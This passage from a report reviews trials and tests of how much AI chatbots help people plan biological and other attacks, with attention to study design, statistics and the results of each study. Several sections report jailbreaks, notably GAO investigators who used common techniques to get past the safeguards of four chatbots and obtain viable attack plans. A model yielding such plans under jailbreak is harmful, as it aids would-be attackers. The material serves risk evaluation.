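Researchers assign people to groups at random so that the most able participants don't all end up with the chatbot. This works well with large groups but less well with small ones. Suppose 4 of 16 participants are unusually skilled, and a researcher randomly splits all 16 into two groups of eight. There is a 57% chance that one group gets at least three of the four, and that imbalance could push the result in either direction.

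The control group can normally use ordinary internet search. If some of its members also use a chatbot at home, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns, the uplift will look smaller than it is. Rules that stop the control group from using books or asking a knowledgeable friend can make the uplift look larger, because the group may then do worse than a real planner would.

Researchers also have to decide whether to leave the chatbot's safeguards on. Testing a version that never refuses shows the most a user could gain, which is more than most people would get from the public version. Leaving the safeguards on may understate what a determined planner could gain, because volunteers may give up on a jailbreak sooner.

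A time limit can also make a chatbot seem more or less useful than it is. Suppose people with a chatbot need two days to finish a task and people without one need five. Only those with the chatbot would finish in a three-day trial, but everyone would finish in a week-long trial, so completion rates would show no benefit even though the chatbot saved three days. But if people need practice to get good answers from a chatbot, a short trial will understate its value.

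Experts then grade the work, ideally without knowing who had the chatbot. They may still favour chatbot users, because chatbots write long, orderly answers full of details that a person might know but not bother to write down. Partial credit can also mislead, because a plan that gets nine of ten essential steps right might score 90% but would still fail. A score can therefore rise sharply, as when a plan goes from three correct steps to nine, without the plan becoming workable, and the final step that makes it workable adds only ten percentage points.

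Researchers replace the dangerous task with a proxy, such as writing a plan. A written plan leaves out the practical work, the materials and the risk of getting caught, so it tests only the skills that people can put into words. Researchers may also split the task into unrelated pieces so that no participant learns the whole process. That is sensible, but the trial then cannot measure any help the chatbot would give in fitting the pieces together.

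### The trials of early 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, RAND, 2024) reports a test of two chatbots from the summer of 2023. Fifteen teams of three researchers played attackers and wrote plans for a biological attack. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the work. The main comparison used 12 teams, three for each of four invented scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and the other two also had a chatbot.

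Four biologists and four security specialists scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The researchers combined the biological and operational scores by multiplying them and taking the square root. This follows the logic of the chain model, since a plan that scores 9 on one and 1 on the other gets only 3, not the 5 that an ordinary average would give.

Teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, and teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30. If chatbots made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to 0.8 points better. The trial is good evidence against a dramatic benefit, but it could easily have missed a modest one because it had so few teams.

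It also partly measured the chatbots' safeguards. One chatbot refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the internet. The other answered more readily, but its users lost time getting around its safeguards and checking its answers.

Results from three extra teams suggest that the people mattered more than the chatbot. Two teams had operational experience but knew little about biology or chatbots, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25 despite having a chatbot. The third, which was skilled at jailbreaking, got the highest score of any team, 5.24, but Mouton and colleagues attributed this mainly to careful reading of published research. Fewer experts graded that team's plan, and they graded it without the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. The graders did not consider any team's plan satisfactory.

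OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 people, called students, who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group could also use GPT-4. Participants had up to five hours for five written tasks, each about a different stage of creating a biological threat. The graders did not know who had used the model.

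On a 10-point scale, GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. It did not save either group any time. The biologists' larger gain could reflect their expertise or their lack of safeguards, and the trial can't separate the two. They had a research version that answered everything, while the students had the public version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals.

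OpenAI reported that none of the differences was statistically significant, but this depended on a correction for multiple comparisons. A researcher who makes 50 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold should expect two or three false positives. The Bonferroni correction, a common remedy, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which in this example lowers it to 0.1%. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if total accuracy had been its only measure. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, made the same point and questioned whether researchers should rely on statistical significance at all.

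The correction reduces false alarms, but missing a real danger may be the worse mistake when the subject is a possible catastrophe, as OpenAI argued. With 25 people in each group, even an uncorrected test would miss a difference of half a standard deviation nearly half the time. Taken together, the two trials suggest that the chatbots of 2023 gave at most a modest advantage in planning. One reason may be that people without a chatbot already did well, since participants found relevant information online more easily than OpenAI had expected.

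### Anthropic's planning trials and ASL-3

Few companies had published anything similar by mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI companies in July and listed a trial for only one, Anthropic. It listed none for OpenAI, presumably because the company's 2024 trial tested a much older model.

Anthropic described its trial in the system card, or safety report, that it published with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. Groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Average scores were 25% for the control group, 42% for people with Sonnet 4, and 63% for people with Opus 4.

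Anthropic expressed uplift as a ratio, which was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. It considered a ratio of up to 2.8 acceptable and 5 or more a significant additional risk. Opus 4 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it too close to the limit to rule out the need for stricter protections.

A ratio was an odd choice for this trial because the control group scored 25%. Even perfect plans would have scored only four times as much, so no model could have reached 5. The ratio is also very uncertain. Anthropic gives a margin of 13 percentage points for both the control group and the Opus 4 group. If these are margins of error, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3 at the extremes, a range that includes both acceptable and alarming results.

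Anthropic released Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which included automated filters meant to block a narrow range of dangerous content. The trial was one reason for this decision. Deloitte's specialists had also questioned the model over three days and found substantially more risk in some parts of the process than before, and the model had improved on automated virology tasks. Anthropic called the measures "precautionary and provisional" (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*).

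Every participant in the trial made critical errors, including those with Opus 4. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that people with Claude 4 models made substantially fewer. Fewer errors leave less to correct, but a single fatal error still makes a plan fail, so the improvement matters most to someone who could find and fix the errors that remain.

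The same article presents the result as an update to RAND's. Models had clearly improved in two years, but the trials also differed in other ways. RAND's teams included people with relevant experience and had seven weeks, and their chatbots often refused to help. Anthropic's participants had two days and a model that did not refuse. The short deadline and the lack of safeguards could both have increased the measured benefit of using a chatbot, so comparing the two trials can't show how much of the change came from better models.

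### Fifty-seven novices and eight sets of tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of skills. The researchers, mainly from the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. They drew tasks from eight sets, ranging from multiple-choice questions to long programming problems, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Participants given AI could use several models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and check one against another. The others searched the internet with AI summaries switched off.

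Ten participants with no scientific background answered written questions over two months, with the models for one task and without them for the next. Comparing each person with themselves removes differences in ability, but the results on written questions depend on ten people. The other 47 participants, who had technical backgrounds and could program, usually did one long task each, with or without the models.

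The study's main finding is that novices with models were more accurate than those without, answering just over 17% of questions correctly compared with about 5%, or about three and a half times as many. The study describes them as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). Its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so there is little doubt that the models helped these participants with these tasks, though those with models still got more than four in five answers wrong.

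Novices did better with the models on seven of the eight sets. The exception was a long virology task, on which they scored 53% with models and 58% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect this removed much of the models' advantage. If so, models help novices partly by finding the right source. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the task's instructions, so its results are less reliable than the others.

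On four sets of questions, Zhang and colleagues could compare the novices with experts who used the internet but no AI. Novices with models beat the experts on three, including one about human pathogens (41% against 31%), but lost on the fourth, about molecular biology (25% against 33%). The comparison probably favors the novices, because they had ample time while the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

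The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On the molecular biology test, the models scored 49%, nearly twice as much as the novices who used them. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Deferring helps on a test whose questions the models answer well, but in a real project it would be dangerous for the user, because someone who can't recognise a model's mistake will act on it.

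The participants also couldn't reliably tell when they were right. When they said they were completely confident, those with models were right about 45% of the time and those without about 35%. Having the models made people more confident overall and made their confidence a somewhat better guide to whether they were right, but they were still far too confident.

The models seem to have helped partly by catching errors. An automated analysis of the participants' written responses found corrections of major errors 37 percentage points more often when people had the models. That estimate is very uncertain (95% interval 6 to 67 points), but it fits the idea that a chatbot's main advantage over a manual is diagnosing problems. However, only 12% of participants rated error detection as the most useful kind of help, compared with 35% for explanations of concepts.

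Nearly 90% of the participants with models gave no indication of difficulty getting past the safeguards. This figure is based on what participants mentioned in their responses, so it does not measure how often the models refused.

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) contrasts this study with a trial by the research group Active Site, published the same month, in which access to chatbots did not significantly improve novices' success in a real laboratory.

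### The Virology Capabilities Test

One of the eight sets was the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which AI companies also use to track their models. SecureBio helped write it to measure how well someone can solve practical problems in a virology laboratory. In the version most companies report, each question combines text with an image, and the test-taker selects which of several statements are true. An answer counts as correct only if it includes every true statement and no false ones.

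The test became widely known in 2025, when OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even on questions in the experts' own specialities. The result is impressive but easy to misread, because the questions are hard even for specialists, who averaged 22%, and the all-or-nothing marking magnifies small differences in knowledge.

Suppose every question has five statements and a person judges each one independently. Someone who judges 74% of the statements correctly will get all five right on 22% of the questions (0.74 × 0.74 × 0.74 × 0.74 × 0.74 = 0.22). The table applies the same calculation to other scores, using Zhang and colleagues' results for people and Anthropic's September 2026 result for its model Claude Mythos 5.1.

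| Who answered | Questions entirely right | Implied accuracy per statement |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with the internet | 5% | 55% |
| Experts with the internet | 22% | 74% |
| Novices with several models | 28% | 77% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 alone | 58% | 90% |

The right-hand column is approximate, because real questions vary in length and their statements are related, but it shows the differences more clearly. Novices who relied on the internet did only slightly better than someone tossing a coin for each statement. With models, novices did slightly better than the experts, and the newest models do much better than both.

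The test also presents a problem that someone has already noticed, along with the relevant details and the right picture. A beginner in a laboratory would have to notice the problem, choose the details and supply the picture before a chatbot could help. By May 2025, Anthropic considered the test saturated because even its older models had passed the expert average. A high score still shows that a model knows a lot of virology, but it can no longer help a company show that a new model is safe.

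### Newer models, fewer comparisons

Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI expected some successors of o3 to reach the high-risk class in its safety framework. This was a much stronger warning than OpenAI's earlier finding that GPT-4 gave "mild uplift". Since then, OpenAI and Google have mainly published tests of their models working alone, so most of the recent company evidence from tests with people comes from Anthropic.

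In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview that covered two uplift trials. In the virology trial, biologists with doctorates averaged 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1 with the model's help, compared with 0.37 for those who had only the internet. According to *Section 2*, a digest of the card, users of the new model made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for users of Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Users of the still older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, so either progress between models was not steady or the groups were too small to show it.

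The virology trial matters because its participants were already experts. If written scores reflect real ability, people with relevant training can gain a lot too, and they have fewer practical skills left to learn than novices do.

Two months later, Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 relied more on ratings than on comparisons. Five teams, each with a biologist, an operational expert and an experienced chatbot user, reported moderate to high uplift in planning a catastrophic biological attack, but reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. The card mentions no teams working without the model, so the uplift is the participants' own estimate of how much the model helped them.

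In a separate chemistry trial, seven chemists had the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reported significant uplift, but with three people in the comparison group, one unusually good or bad chemist could change the result.

According to the card, pairs of one biologist and one chatbot expert spent 16 hours on a defensive task, a strategy to protect crops from a hypothetical disease. Expert graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. If that is right, the model saved months. But the graders based their estimate on imagining the work, and a control group that did even part of it without AI would have been better evidence.

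In the same exercise, two of the three teams with general biologists beat all three teams with specialists, which suggested that the model had made up for missing expertise. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists did slightly better. Both results are consistent with the model narrowing the gap between specialists and generalists, but neither shows that the model closes the gap.

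The September card for Mythos 5.1 also shows how much ratings depend on the rater. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero. MCNAIR's outside review notes that Anthropic's judgement about the most advanced weapons risks depends mostly on human-run exercises of this kind. Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. If it does, and its competitors publish no trials either, the public evidence will become more out of date.

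In August 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5 with added safeguards, could give a malicious actor "significant uplift". The published results support this for research and planning, but they don't show that anyone could produce a complete, workable plan. They also suggest that the benefit depends on the user. In the September exercises, people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while the rest carried them forward. A planner with some training may therefore get more usable help than a complete beginner, even if the beginner's test scores rise by a larger factor.

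### Conventional attacks are almost untested

By mid-2026, researchers had published only about a dozen controlled trials of how much chatbots help people with biology, and many had fewer than 60 participants. Other weapons have received even less attention. In 2025, Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own. It left nuclear and radiological tests to a US government agency and did not publish the results.

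Companies concentrate on biology because a successful biological attack could do exceptional harm. But Mouton and colleagues found that only 36 of the 209,706 attacks recorded in the Global Terrorism Database over 50 years involved a biological weapon, or about one in 5,800. Nearly all the rest were conventional attacks, for which researchers have mostly run compliance tests. These tests count how often a chatbot answers but don't compare people who use it with people who don't.

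The biology results can't be used to estimate uplift for conventional attacks. On the VCT, the control group scored close to chance, so a model had plenty of room to help. People can already plan a simple attack fairly well without a model, so a trial would probably find little uplift. But some conventional plots involve demanding technical work, as the Norwegian case showed. Uplift could be substantial for those plots, though nobody has published a good measurement of it.

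Researchers could start with harmless substitute tasks. They could ask novices, with or without a chatbot, to find a fault in a household appliance or organise a complicated but ordinary journey. This would measure how well chatbots teach practical work in general without giving anyone dangerous information.

A future trial could also test persistence, which the written trials mostly leave out. Most participants in Zhang and colleagues' written tasks received an hourly wage, so they had a reason to continue even when they were making no progress. A would-be attacker can give up at any time. If the trial let volunteers stop whenever they liked and recorded when they did, it could show whether a chatbot keeps people going who would otherwise have quit.

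## Trials in the laboratory: whether advice becomes practical success

In the written trial by Zhang and colleagues, chatbots more than tripled the share of questions that novices answered correctly. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site tested whether chatbots also improve novices' results in a laboratory. Access to chatbots did not measurably help novices complete a demanding series of tasks, though it probably helped a little with some of them. The trial had too few successes to measure a modest benefit, and the models it used are now more than a year old.

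### Eight weeks at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet, with chatbots and AI search summaries blocked. Most participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so many of these "novices" knew some biology but had seldom practised it.

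The participants had 39 four-hour sessions between June 26 and August 22 to attempt five tasks: measuring out small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Active Site treated cell growth, DNA assembly and virus production as the core tasks because together they represent the skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. It kept the tasks unconnected so that nobody would learn a dangerous process from start to finish.

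Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to work out a method, pick what they needed from a list that included irrelevant items, and learn to use the equipment. They could try as often as they liked. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology content, so filtering could not have caused a poor result.

Active Site registered its main measure of success in advance. All participants had four hours of training in using chatbots before they were randomly assigned to groups, and the scientists judging the results did not know which group had produced them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies, helped pay for the trial, but Hong and colleagues report that the funders had no authority over its design.

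### What the two groups achieved

Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The ratios in the table show how many times as likely the chatbot group was to succeed as the group without chatbots.

| Task | With chatbots | Internet only | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring out liquids | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
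| Growing cells | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The difference for growing cells came closest (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with chatbots succeeded in growing cells, compared with 63% of those without (P = 0.025). But Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks at once. A Bonferroni correction for just four tasks would lower the threshold to 0.0125, which this result does not meet.

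Chatbots also seem to have saved time on the cell task. Half of the chatbot group had succeeded by day 31, while the internet group took until day 45. The successful chatbot users typically needed three attempts instead of four.

Hong and colleagues then divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, more of the chatbot group than of the comparison group completed the step. These results overlap as evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. A statistical model that allows for this gives an estimated probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that chatbots helped people progress. Some of the people in the chatbot group who didn't finish might have done so with more time.

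### A difference of one person

The main result depends on so few successes that two more in the chatbot group would have put that group ahead. One more would have made the two rates almost equal, at 6.5% and 6.6%.

The P value of 0.759 for the main result means that if chatbots made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the chatbot group about 76% of the time. It does not mean there is a 76% probability that chatbots have no effect. Active Site tested only for a benefit (a one-sided test), so the high P value doesn't rule out that chatbots hindered participants.

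Active Site had planned for much higher success rates, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the chatbot group would complete the core tasks. About 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a difference that large nine times in ten. Given five successes in the internet group, the chatbot group would have needed 13 for a statistically significant result.

A standard formula shows how many people a trial needs to detect a smaller effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from p₁ to p₂, using the usual two-sided 5% test, each group needs roughly

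n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where 7.85 comes from the chosen error rates. For a doubling from 6% to 12%, this gives 7.85 × (0.0564 + 0.1056) / 0.0036, or about 350 people per group. A one-sided test would need about 280. Active Site had fewer than 80, and Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an approximate doubling. A real benefit of that size would have gone undetected about two times in three.

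The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't rule out an effect, but the trial makes very large effects unlikely. If 27% of novices with these models could complete the core tasks, the chance that four or fewer out of 77 would do so would be about one in a million. If the true rate were 12%, the chance would be about 4%.

The trial therefore gives a better idea of how often novices with chatbots succeed than of how much the chatbots help. The true success rate with chatbots is probably between 2% and 13%. Chatbots could still have doubled the success rate, for example from 3% to 6%, if the internet group did unusually well by chance.

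Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model to get a more precise answer. Such a model estimates how probable different effects are, given the data and some starting assumptions. They estimated that chatbots make success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimate for the three core tasks together is 1.3, even though the chatbot group did slightly worse on them, because the model draws on the tasks where that group did better.

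That is reasonable if chatbots help about equally with similar tasks, but less reasonable if they help with some and mislead people on others. Hong and colleagues added this analysis because so few people had finished, so it is also weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned. A modest benefit is still the best reading of the results as a whole.

The data also show how multiplying average success rates can mislead. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language summary, describes the chance of completing the core tasks as the product of the chances for each. Participants had to grow cells before they could attempt the virus task, so completing the core tasks meant succeeding at the virus and DNA tasks. Multiplying the averages for those two predicts that 2.8% of the chatbot group and 2.2% of the internet group would finish. The actual rate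 was about twice as high as predicted in the chatbot group and three times as high in the internet group, because people who managed one task tended to manage the other.

### Most forecasters expected more

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the results before they came out. The group consisted of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions.

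| Who predicted | Internet only | With chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists overestimated the novices the most. This fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's finding that weapons scientists at first underestimated how much others would need to know. But 17 virologists is a small sample, and their predictions imply that chatbots would make success only about 1.3 times as likely, close to the Bayesian model's estimate. So they may have misjudged how hard the work is for beginners more than how much a chatbot helps.

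Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters how likely it was that people would cause, deliberately or by accident, a disease outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after the forecasters learned the trial's results. The forecasters treated the trial as relevant but far from decisive, which seems right, since it tests only one of the things such an outbreak would depend on.

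### Wrong advice and inexperienced hands

The people with chatbots sent them an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded a picture, even though sharing pictures is one of the main ways to get a chatbot's help diagnosing a problem. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the chatbot group became less convinced that chatbots were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that chatbots would have helped them.

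The trial partly contradicts research on tacit knowledge, which would suggest that chatbots help most with work people can do on paper and least with work that depends on touch and sight. Chatbots seemed to help most with growing cells, which requires clean technique and the ability to see whether the cells are healthy. Researchers had expected this task to be hard to learn without a teacher, but more than half of the internet group managed it. Chatbots did worst on the DNA task, which begins with a problem that people can solve entirely on a computer.

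For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and their colleagues at SecureBio and RAND compared the participants' conversations with the models to the laboratory notebooks. According to the original records, 56 of the 77 people in the chatbot group had requested the right pieces of DNA, but only 12 had completed the task, so most seemed to have failed because they lacked practical skill.

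According to the notebooks, many participants had requested several pieces, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. Others had the right pieces but chose an unsuitable method. Only 29 of the original 56 people made a final attempt that could have worked. Twelve succeeded, which is 41% of those 29 and 21% of all 56.

Better advice might therefore have made a substantial difference. Sixty people in the chatbot group got as far as requesting materials. If they had all started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who spotted the right plan may also have been better at the practical work. Even among people with a workable plan, more than half failed.

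Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. If so, people who used chatbots more skilfully should have done better, but in the trial neither heavier use nor uploading more pictures predicted success at growing cells. This is weak evidence, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and those who were struggling may have asked more questions. A future trial could test the idea by giving a randomly chosen half of the chatbot users much longer training.

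### Smaller laboratory studies

Other hands-on studies have been much smaller. In a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory attempted a standard biotechnology task. Some had a reasoning model, an AI that works through a problem before answering, and the others had only the internet. Those with the model tended to do better, but the difference was not statistically significant, and wrong answers from the model sometimes hindered participants.

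A study that small can detect only a very large effect. If four of five people with a chatbot succeeded, compared with one of five without, chance alone would produce a result at least that favourable to the chatbot about 10% of the time. The pilot was more useful for finding out what goes wrong when a beginner tries to follow a chatbot's advice.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares uplift studies for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, lists a controlled laboratory study by Anthropic with eight participants. The study found no evidence of uplift, but with so few participants it was unlikely to detect a modest effect.

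The UK's AI Security Institute described its own laboratory work in a December 2025 report on AI trends. Hong and colleagues group that work with the Los Alamos and Anthropic studies as small, short or both. The institute also found that models had overtaken people with doctorates at troubleshooting laboratory problems. That is evidence that the models give good advice, but Active Site's trial shows that beginners may benefit little from it.

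### How far results from 2025 carry over

The most obvious objection to Active Site's result is that the trial used old models. Participants mostly used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 arrived only in the seventh week. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found, and handle badly worded questions better. They think future trials might find more uplift. Beginners could benefit as much from models that understand their badly worded questions as from better advice.

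Other tests show that newer models still have weaknesses in laboratory work. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five AI agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the scoring criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge. The scoring follows what the original laboratory decided, so it may penalise a different choice that would also have worked.

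*BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) found a similar pattern in questions about laboratory procedures. Models were better at reasoning from evidence to a conclusion than at judging, as an expert would, which approach was likely to work best.

An expert could supply the missing hint, but a novice might spend a week following a poor suggestion.

Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with models released in 2026. In November, the AI company Reflection wrote in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that its own laboratory trials were at an early stage. It had completed a small written trial, in which novices had five hours to plan how to make a dangerous virus, using either Reflection's new model or a competitor's, Kimi K3. Such a trial can show whether releasing the new model adds to the existing risk, but not how much a chatbot helps compared with the internet alone, because every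 participant had a chatbot.

After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey expected only 7% of a chatbot group to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. These forecasts now look low, given how quickly models have improved and how many people failed the DNA task because they had the wrong plan. But better advice won't prevent every practical mistake. For today's models, Active Site's estimate of the benefit is more likely to be too low than too high, but nobody has measured the size of the error.

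The figures for the internet group should stay useful for longer. Experts disagreed before the trial about how often beginners would succeed without AI, and the trial measured a rate that future researchers can use for comparison.

### Whether trained people gain more

Some critics think novices are the wrong people to study, because a novice would have to improve a great deal to become dangerous, while someone with relevant training may need help with only one or two steps. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* similarly raises the possibility that experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge.

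But good advice doesn't remove the slow parts of an experiment, even for people who know how to use it. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers, who have advantages that novices lack, use AI a lot but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

Active Site's data can't show whether chatbots help trained biologists in the laboratory, because everyone in the trial was close to a beginner. Within that group, prior experience in biology did not clearly change how much chatbots helped with growing cells. No randomised trial seems to have compared trained biologists' laboratory work with and without a chatbot. Anthropic's trials with biologists who had doctorates found substantial gains, but only on written plans.

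The number of people in each group also matters. In an invented example, help raises the success rate of 1,000 novices from 5% to 7% and that of 50 trained people from 40% to 60%. This adds 20 successes among the novices and 10 among the trained people. If there were 200 trained people, it would add 40 among them. A laboratory trial can estimate the success rates, but not how many people in either group would want to attack.

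### What a supervised laboratory leaves out

Active Site gave its participants a fully equipped laboratory, the materials they asked for and a legitimate reason to be there. A planner would have to arrange all of this while staying hidden. Hong and colleagues also warn that the separate tasks, some of them simplified, don't show that anyone could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project. The success rate of about 5% therefore overstates how often the same person, given the same time, would succeed in a real plot.

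Other conditions made success harder than it might be for a determined planner. Participants worked four hours a day for at most eight weeks, could not study at home, and could not ask an expert for help, even by email. Someone with a year to spend could learn from many more failures, as Aum Shinrikyo did.

It is easier to predict how these differences affect the success rate than how they affect the uplift. If participants had also had to plan a laboratory from scratch, chatbots might have helped more, because much of that work is research. Or chatbots might have made little difference, because participants might not have been able to get the equipment. The trial holds the other stages of the chain fixed to measure skill alone. This is a sensible design, but policymakers have to account for those stages when they interpret the results.

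### What such trials can settle

One of the trial's researchers drew five lessons from it for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The first is that a trial like this takes months, while a company may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. AI companies launched four new leading models during the eight weeks of laboratory work. METR therefore suggests running laboratory trials about twice a year, independently of any one release, and using them to check whether faster written tests are still reliable.

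This plan depends on being able to correct a mistake. If a trial finds that a model on a company's own servers helps attackers more than expected, the company can strengthen the safeguards. It can't do that for copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so the evidence would have to come before the release.

The second lesson is that skilled staff are a bigger obstacle than money. The trial took four people more than a year. It cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million that METR gives as the cost of one well-known set of biology test questions. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model to a trial is fairly cheap, although each extra group needs enough participants to produce a useful result.

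METR expects studies of expert teams working on new threats to be much harder to run than studies of novices following established methods, because experts are hard to recruit and success at original research is hard to define. It wants researchers to start piloting the expert studies now.

Its fourth lesson is that a trial can underestimate what a model will eventually make possible, because people may take months to learn to use the model well or build useful tools around it. Still, if chatbots raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 22%, even a repeat the size of Active Site's trial would probably detect the increase more than four times in five.

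Finally, METR says companies should build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. Filters for dangerous biology can take months to develop, and using them early gives companies time to find weaknesses and block fewer legitimate scientific questions.

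## What bypassing a chatbot's safeguards adds

Most of the novices in Active Site's laboratory failed even with unfiltered models. Someone planning an attack with a public chatbot must first get past its safeguards. Several tests in 2025 and 2026 found that this is often easy and some chatbots give harmful answers without any jailbreak. The value of those answers depends on what the person could have got from a search engine, a book or a model with no safeguards.

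### The GAO's four covert tests

In spring 2026, GAO covertly tested the four most used platforms, Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. It randomly assigned two platforms to each of two scenarios, an attack meant to cause mass casualties and one meant to cause economic harm. GAO released the results in November, labelling the platforms A to D without revealing which was which.

*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the tests, says the investigators posed as ordinary users with limited knowledge of AI. They planned to stop testing a platform once it produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any. Every platform produced some in less than 12 hours. Each one also refused requests, removed information or suspended the account, but the investigators got around the safeguards every time, using techniques that GAO describes as common.

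GAO then asked experts, including a bomb squad commander, to assess the plans, and sent investigators to look at the places the chatbots had suggested. It judged all four plans viable. Brinsa explains that this meant someone with the information could probably carry them out. The investigators did not build or attack anything, and they did not verify every step because of safety and time constraints.

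GAO tested each platform only once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). Four successes in four attempts are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 40%. The tests are good evidence that the safeguards on all four platforms could fail, but they don't show how often that happens or which platform's safeguards are weakest.

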